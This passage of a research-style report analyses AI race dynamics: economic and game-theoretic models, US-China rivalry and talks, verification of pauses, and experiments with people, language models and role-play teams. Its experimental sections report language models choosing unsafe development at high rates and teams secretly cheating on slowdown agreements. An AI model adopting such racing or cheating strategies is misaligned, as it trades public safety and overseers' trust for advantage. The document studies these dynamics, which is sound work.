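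In the last row, a firm that loses little when its rival advances also profits more when both firms advance, so it gives up more by agreeing to slow down together. A sheltered home market could therefore make mutual restraint harder, even between firms with no hostility towards each other. This row is the least intuitive, because a firm that loses little when its rival advances might seem to have less reason to race.

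More competitors don't necessarily prevent restraint when each can see what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, where stopping is permanent, the upper limit on how far a race goes also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and that the last one left will prefer to stop too.

### When competition delays deployment

Choi and colleagues study the decision to release a product that may be unsafe. In their model, each of two firms can deploy in the first period, or test its product and deploy in the second. Early deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

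In one example, a product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. It earns its maker 1 per period if it is safe and has the whole market, and costs its maker 5 if it is unsafe. Early release loses 0.2 on average in the first period, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If a perfect test is available, the two firms make the most money together by waiting for it.

But suppose the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market instead of half. This advantage matters only if the rival's product is also safe. If the two risks are independent, both products are safe 64 percent of the time, so the advantage is worth 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.19. That is slightly less than the expected loss of 0.2 from going first alone. But if the rival is releasing early anyway, the two firms share the first-period market and each one's expected loss halves to 0.1. Early release is then worthwhile, so both firms may deploy untested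 products out of what Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out".

Similar products make this worse. If the two products are always either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both are safe rises to 80 percent and the advantage rises to 0.24, so each firm would go first even if its rival waited.

When tests are poor, similarity can have the opposite effect. A firm then learns a lot about its own product from a rival's release, so each has a reason to let the other go first. Both may wait even though they would earn more by deploying together. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, competition first makes firms deploy too early, then too late. Once the risk is high enough, no firm would deploy early with or without competition.

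State support could remove this caution by covering part of a firm's losses. In the example, cutting the cost of an unsafe product from 5 to 3 turns the expected first-period loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.2. The firm would then skip the test even if it had no rival.

Closing the market could reduce the rush. If each firm sold only in its own country, neither could take customers from the other, so the first-mover advantage between them would disappear. They might still compete in other countries and with firms at home. The model is a better guide to ordinary product failures than to a loss of control over AI, because it assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing its product.

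### From firms to national industries

The models make different assumptions about what competitors choose and who suffers from a mistake, which limits how far their results apply to countries.

| Model | Competitors | What each chooses | Who suffers from a disaster | Can they react to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms | How to split resources between speed and safety | Everyone | No |
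| Gan | Any number of labs, usually three | Share of compute for capability research | Every lab | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Speed at every moment | Both firms | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | Two firms | When to deploy | The firm responsible and the public | Partly, in the second period |

The reason for racing towards a bad prize applies at least as well to countries as to firms, because a country that gave up its AI programme would still suffer if a foreign one caused a global catastrophe. The hazard externality also applies to any government that ignores harm abroad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure, in which countries may face a trade-off between advancing AI and adopting safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think others aren't taking comparable measures.

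An extra competitor gives the leaders much more reason to hurry only if it is near the frontier. In Gan's contest, a fourth lab that arrives two years after three equal leaders has about a 5 percent chance of the prize, so it gives them little extra reason to hurry. Most sovereign AI programmes are less ambitious than that fourth lab. A subsidy that brought a European or South Korean developer level with the leaders would matter much more.

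The result on extra resources is harder to apply because firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model take their resources as given and decide only how to use them. A government can raise its subsidies when a rival does, which would itself be a race, and can also require that part of the money goes to safety. Merging domestic firms would reduce the number of competitors at home but not abroad.

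Gan's common rule does not carry over if only one country adopts it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind, learns from the leader and never slows down. If the leading country's labs kept to 0.06 percent research, this rival would overtake them after about 14 months. Staying ahead until the end requires at least 0.85 percent. The safest constant research share that keeps the lead, after accounting for the drawbacks of delay, is 2.5 percent. At that share, the global risk is 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the rival.

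Some domestic safety rules would raise the global risk. Gan considers a ceiling on monthly danger, which forces the leading country to slow down whenever its own development would exceed it. The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's labs, considered alone, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up. A rule that instead holds the leader to 5 percent research and 25 percent safety throughout lowers the global risk to 41 percent. These figures rest on the same illustrative inputs as before, and on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

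## Whether governments are in an arms race

Gan assumes that the foreign rival never slows down, whatever the leading country does. If China or the United States would in fact hold back when the other did, they could avoid much of the danger Gan describes, so their motives matter as much as their budgets. In an arms race, each state builds up because the other does and judges its security by its position relative to the other.

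### Signs of a race

American officials say openly that their goal is to be ahead of other countries in AI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

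The Chinese evidence is less direct. The Communist Party has called for "extraordinary measures" on chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's Eddie Wu has announced a roadmap, with more than $53 billion of investment, towards artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant fields). However, Wu speaks for a company, not the government. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites a report that China restricts foreign travel by people doing advanced AI work, which suggests that officials regard their knowledge as a state secret.

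Späth, an analyst at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post". His subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", refers only to other countries, which are not in the same race. They can adapt open-weight models, which now catch up with the best closed models in three to six months. That short lag weakens his claim about the two leaders, because finishing first is worth a great deal only if the winner can do something decisive before a follower catches up.

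Wallace's test for an arms race, which Scharre uses, requires spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year and rivalry to drive that growth. The money raised by China's national chip fund grew by about 11 percent a year between its 2019 and 2024 rounds, up from about 8 percent a year between its first two. The later rate would narrowly pass the first half of the test, although Wallace wrote it for military budgets. The second half is harder to satisfy, because China's drive for self-reliance began before the American chip controls sped it up, and most of the American tightening closed gaps in earlier rules. Also, most American data centres are paid for by private companies that expect to profit.

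### Doubts about the race

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which quotes him, adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. These companies know more about AI than officials do and benefit from policies that help them compete. Groups in that position have exaggerated foreign threats before.

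The same paper points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first. The American government has also been inconsistent. It let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China, which a government set on winning above all else would probably not have done.

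China's AI Plus programme also fits this view, because its targets concern how widely people use AI rather than how advanced the models are. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo argues that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian firms with few or no links to the armed forces. He writes that people concerned with AI alignment first popularised controlling compute because they worried about misuse of AI in general, and that the focus later narrowed to China.

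These arguments have limits. The claim that governments are racing can be true even if American companies profit from it. A government with a secret superintelligence programme would probably also talk publicly about using AI in hospitals and factories. A country can pursue both wide adoption and frontier research, since customers pay for better models.

On this record, American statements fit the part of the definition about relative position, and Chinese chip policy since 2019 fits the part about reacting to a rival. Neither government clearly fits both parts on frontier models. The United States looks more like it is racing to build AGI, while China looks more like it is racing to end its dependence on the United States.

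### How a believed race becomes a real one

China may not be racing now, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Triolo calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy", driven by fear of what happens if the other side gets AGI first.

A government can easily mistake commercial progress for a state build-up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how rival states could signal that they are holding back, gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which surpassed the best human players. Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected DeepMind's abilities with those of the United States as a whole. An offer to talk can also arouse suspicion. When the American and Chinese governments were planning AI talks in July 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state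 media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency.

How much suspicion it takes to start a race depends on what each government stands to gain and lose.

### Four games from one set of payoffs

Suppose two equally capable countries each decide whether to race for a powerful AI or hold back. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, and losing to a safe winner is worth −1. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. A disaster is worth −D to each country, whoever causes it. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if one country races and 15 percent if both do.

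A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5 | −0.9 − 0.1D |
| Country races | 0.9 − 0.1D | −0.15D |

For example, a country that races alone has a 90 percent chance of a safe win, worth 1, and a 10 percent chance of losing D. If both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so the gains and losses cancel and only the risk of disaster remains.

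The best choice depends on D. The last row below also changes the chance of disaster when both countries race.

| D | Risk if both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 15% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.75 | Assurance game |
| 30 | 15% | 0.5 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −4.5 | Restraint always best |
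| 3 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | Chicken |

When D is 2, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −0.3, although each would get 0.5 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its word.

When D is 5, a country whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is 0.5 rather than the 0.4 it would get from racing. If the rival races, the country does better by racing as well. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A country should hold back only if it is at least 87 percent confident that its rival will too, so believing there is about a one-in-seven chance that the rival will race is enough to start a race that neither wants. When D is 10, the confidence needed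 falls to 40 percent.

Once D exceeds 18, a country does best to hold back even if its rival races. Joining the race would raise the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. When D is 30, that adds an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the 0.9 the country would gain by competing.

In a game of chicken, each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. A government that convinces its rival it will never slow down can make the rival give way, but if both try this, they get the worst outcome. Public vows to win are therefore hard to interpret. A government might make them because it intends to race whatever its rival does, or because it hopes to frighten its rival into stopping.

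Closing markets makes defeat worse in these games. If trade let the loser share enough of the benefits that losing to a safe winner did it no harm, the confidence needed at a D of 5 would fall from 87 to 64 percent. Restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did once D exceeded 8.5, rather than 18. However, trade would not change the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back, because a country that does so never loses to a safe winner. The game at a D of 2 would therefore remain a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, open markets reduce only the incentive to race that comes from fear of being left behind.

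### What published models add

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, model a race between two identical players who start in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable (summarised in Tan, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The model also accounts for the returns that countries earn on their investment before AGI arrives and for their beliefs about when it will come.

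Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two countries are identical. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. They find four kinds of outcome, depending on the cost of catastrophe, the size of the lead and how much winning matters:

- In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is a race. This is most likely when the two countries are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe.
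- In "Trust", both prefer a mutual pause, but each fears that the other will race.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause because catastrophe would be too costly.
- In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a small chance to overtake a careful leader.

Subversion is the most relevant case for a leader considering slowing down alone, because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity. An open market and a smaller advantage for the winner both make a pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can then be sure that a sprint would succeed.

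Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium now but argue that this room is growing as more people take the danger seriously. They cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition. Polls are also only indirect evidence of what governments choose, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

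Tan is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI in a race that has already begun. The second to deploy gets almost nothing, and a disaster hurts both equally. Because this harm enters both players' payoffs whether they wait or deploy, a larger disaster doesn't make either player wait longer. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

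This happens in the worked example if the chance of disaster is changed to 10 percent whether one country races or both do. A country whose rival is racing then gets −0.9 − 0.1D by holding back and −0.1D by racing. Racing is better by 0.9 for any value of D, because holding back would not make disaster less likely.

Tan's disagreement with Roussel and colleagues therefore depends partly on how much danger the second racer adds. If it adds 5 percentage points, a country should hold back against a racing rival once D exceeds 18. If it adds only 1 point, D has to exceed 90. A country that thinks its own programme is much safer than its rival's may believe it adds no danger. The two models also describe different moments. If the risk is 10 percent whether one country races or both do, it cancels out only once each country assumes the other will race. Before then, with a D of 5, the two can still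 hold back together, because racing alone would give each of them 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The effect of an accident also depends on how quickly followers can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frightening but limited accident could make a pause more attractive by making loss of control seem worse. Tan expects such "warning shots" to fail because the winner would still take everything. But if followers can copy a frontier model within months, as Späth reports, the second player would get far more than Tan assumes, and the suicide region would shrink.

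Tan proposes closing this region either by making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for 2D, the harm to both players, or by sharing the prize. Liability can work within a country, but no court could easily make the United States or China pay, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Sharing the prize is closer to what open markets already do, although a government would have to trust the winner to keep sharing.

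### What each side can see

In the assurance game, a country needs to be confident that its rival is holding back, and closed markets make this harder to observe. Triolo warns that American companies are moving towards keeping their most advanced models private, which would make it harder for other governments, including allied ones, to tell how close anyone was to AGI. He fears that a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to reach AGI might attack data centres, or that China might act against Taiwan, where the best chips are made.

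In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability can make a very decisive race more dangerous. But an agreement needs information about the rival's activities, such as whether it is training a new model, rather than its capability. A government could let inspectors confirm that a data centre is idle without revealing how capable its best model is.

Verification would probably start with chips, because they are easier to count than ideas. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends tracking AI hardware and keeping its supply chain concentrated. It also suggests that the two countries share the locations of their major data centres and updates on their companies' internal AI capabilities. Sharing this information would help each side judge when restraint was needed and prepare for a formal inspection system.

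A ban on chip exports can reduce a rival's compute and also make the rest harder to count. While Chinese companies bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, the sales records of a few foreign firms gave a fair idea of how many chips the country had. Those records don't include the chips SMIC makes for Huawei, and chips that are smuggled or rented through intermediaries leave poor records too.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that despite closure, American and Chinese researchers still work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. But joint safety work may also make AI more capable, expose secrets or let one side plant hidden weaknesses in shared systems. Tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, for example, are risky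 to share because they draw on information that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan calculated what it would take for two countries to keep a pause in AI development. In the calculation, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, and one starts six months behind the other. If both would otherwise race at full speed, a 12-month pause lowers the risk of a global catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent if the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes. If each country's programme stays dangerous until that country finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

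Either country might secretly continue developing AI during a pause. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that detects cheating in time resumes its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, cheating has no advantage over pausing, because the cheater can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what each country gets if both pause.

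"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so the follower needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating after a year, and only 5.7 if it starts after two years.

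Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. In the example, its cost to each country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. Each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so by then both would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The break-even point comes after about 19 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. Other assumptions move that date:

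| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| It takes two months to restart a paused programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't learn from it | Never holds |

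Closure can delay the date or bring it forward. If closure only slowed the follower's learning from the leader's models, the follower would need longer to catch up. Halving the rate of learning raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But a country cut off from foreign technology may build up its own research. If the follower kept its original speed but got only 41 percent of its progress from learning from the leader, it could catch up in 7.6 months, and the agreement could hold for only 2.5 months. China's effort to replace American chips is a step toward this kind of self-reliance, so restrictions that protect a lead today could make a later agreement harder to keep.

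Gan compares the calculation with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is far longer than any agreement in the table. An agreement that also stopped growth in research compute would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, but the chip industry and its customers would probably resist it strongly.

The dates depend on invented payoffs, and deterrence in the example is weak. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but cheating would still go undetected about two times in three. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent would reduce a government's payoff by about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from the original scenario instead of the milder ones in the game, the agreement can hold only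 between the sixth and the tenth month. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart if the follower cheated, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Even with good monitoring, both countries could still race if each expects the other to.

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, but inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Some scholars consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Inspections would probably be especially damaging to two countries that have closed their markets to protect those secrets.

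### US-China talks on AI risk

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not publicly agreed to limit development or inspect each other's work. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first put AI on the agenda of a summit in 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

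Talks resumed under Trump. According to Tsinghua University's CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), he and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. That month the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also announced plans for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Such a protocol is easier to agree on than a pause, because neither country falls behind the other by denying a model to terrorists.

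Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned September meeting as the first official talks between the United States and China devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. The meeting took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This setting makes it easier to exchange concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt talks about accidents.

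Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) portrays the summit as more pomp than substance and reports that Xi said there that AI must develop under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

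An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It can't show that either side is holding back, so it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, regular contact could be more useful, because each government wants a reason to believe the other will show restraint. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for a more self-interested reason, the insight they give the United States into China's advances and weaknesses.

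*Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more sceptical of such diplomacy, describing it as high-profile dialogue between governments that are quietly trying to outdo each other. American policy in the autumn of 2026 fits that description, since the United States began to cut Chinese companies off from chips in foreign data centres less than two months after agreeing to the new dialogue. Still, closing markets hasn't stopped the two governments from discussing safety.

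As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning would also reveal to a rival something about what those models can do. Brookings lists chip controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

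## Experiments on safety choices in a simulated race

The models in the previous sections mostly predict what competitors would do if they calculated well. Researchers have also run simulated races with paid volunteers, language models and role-playing teams to see what players actually do. The volunteers and language models played versions of a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*.

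### The repeated race game

The two players in this game choose between Safe and Unsafe in every round and can respond to each other's earlier choices, unlike the teams in the one-shot race model. A Safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The players also share sales worth 4 units a round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe choice costs 1 unit. A Safe player with an Unsafe rival gets 1.6 units of sales (4 ÷ 2.5) and keeps 0.6 after that cost. A player's earnings in each round are as follows.

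| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe always earns more within a round, and the winner of the race also gets a large prize. But a player who has chosen Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of a setback.

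Han and colleagues simulated a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Two Unsafe players reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two Safe ones but run a risk p of losing everything. When the prize is large and close, both would do better to be Safe once 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which happens above a risk of 33 percent. But Unsafe play keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 percent, because a lone Unsafe player takes the whole prize from a Safe rival. Between 33 and 78 percent, the players race even though it leaves them worse off. This range widens with more competitors, until no level of risk makes players choose safety on their own. When the prize is so distant that sales in each round matter more, most players choose Safe unless the risk is small.

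### One race by hand

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adapted the game for human players. A race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average is nine rounds. The player who has taken the most steps gets 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback.

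Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race between players A and B happens to end after five rounds.

| Round | A chooses | B chooses | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

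A has earned 8.4 units during the race and wins the 100-unit prize, for a total of 108.4 units. But A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36 percent chance of losing everything, and its expected payoff is 69.4 units. B keeps 6.6 units for certain.

If B had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie. Each player would have had 58 units and a 36 percent chance of losing them, for an expected payoff of 37.1. Choosing Safe in that round lowered B's expected payoff by about 30 units. If both had chosen Safe throughout, each would have received 55 units without any risk.

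A single Unsafe choice can be enough to win. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a tie.

### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them at random. Each person represented a company, and the prize was worth £2. Players could see both sides' previous choices, earnings, risk and progress. Many people ran out of time or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

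Each pair played at a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round, alongside what two players would expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Expected payoff if both are always Safe | Expected payoff if both are always Unsafe | How often people chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
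| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but there was practically no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

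The researchers added the 10 percent level after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at 10 percent than at 60 percent. But the three groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. A regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk finds no clear difference between the levels.

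People also behaved very differently from the simulated players in the researchers' own evolutionary model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, at its main setting, predicts 98 percent Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model close to the human results only by making its players' behaviour much more random.

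### Copying a rival and falling behind

The experiment's main findings come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers had not committed to testing for them. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest regression, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high in that case (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607).

The odds of choosing Unsafe are the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe. These odds were an estimated 1.8 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.7. The estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average. If such a player would choose Unsafe half the time after the opponent chose Safe, the player would choose it about 65 percent of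 the time after the opponent chose Unsafe. The probability rises by about 15 percentage points in this example, although the odds rise by 80 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent, but this result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A regression that doesn't separate these cases shows no clear effect of position.

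The type of regression the researchers had planned, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe choices, also gives a smaller estimate of how people respond to an opponent. The coefficient falls to 0.28, an odds ratio of 1.3, and just misses statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although a pair could have become reckless because the two players copied each other early on.

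Even the larger estimate doesn't prove that an unsafe rival causes unsafe play, because the opponents chose freely and were responding to the player. An experimenter could test this by matching people with a computer opponent that chooses at random.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play the two-player race against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with the human results and looked at which feature of the game best predicted each model's Unsafe choices.

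| Player | How often it chose Unsafe | Best predictor of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single feature |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last choice |
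| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Most of the models played far more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues classified the races using eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but played quite differently. It hardly responded to its opponent, and half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

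Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

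It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Other models may do better, but these results are a reason not to substitute language models for officials or executives in studies of racing.

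### Role-playing governments and companies

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, one team plays the American government, another plays the Chinese government, and two more play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort between projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, and a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

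Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, insurers and AI companies, arranged the other 38. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance.

Several patterns recurred:

- Companies sided with their home governments. The Chinese government and its company effectively played as one team, while American companies more often acted behind their government's back.
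- In most games, states raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them.
- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments, but often put off safety research until the most advanced AI was close.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI.
- The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often broke down because someone secretly cheated.

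No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. This fits the claim that racing makes developers deploy too early. However, teams often reached this stage only in the final turn, when waiting would probably have ended their chance to win, whereas a real company can release its product a few months later.

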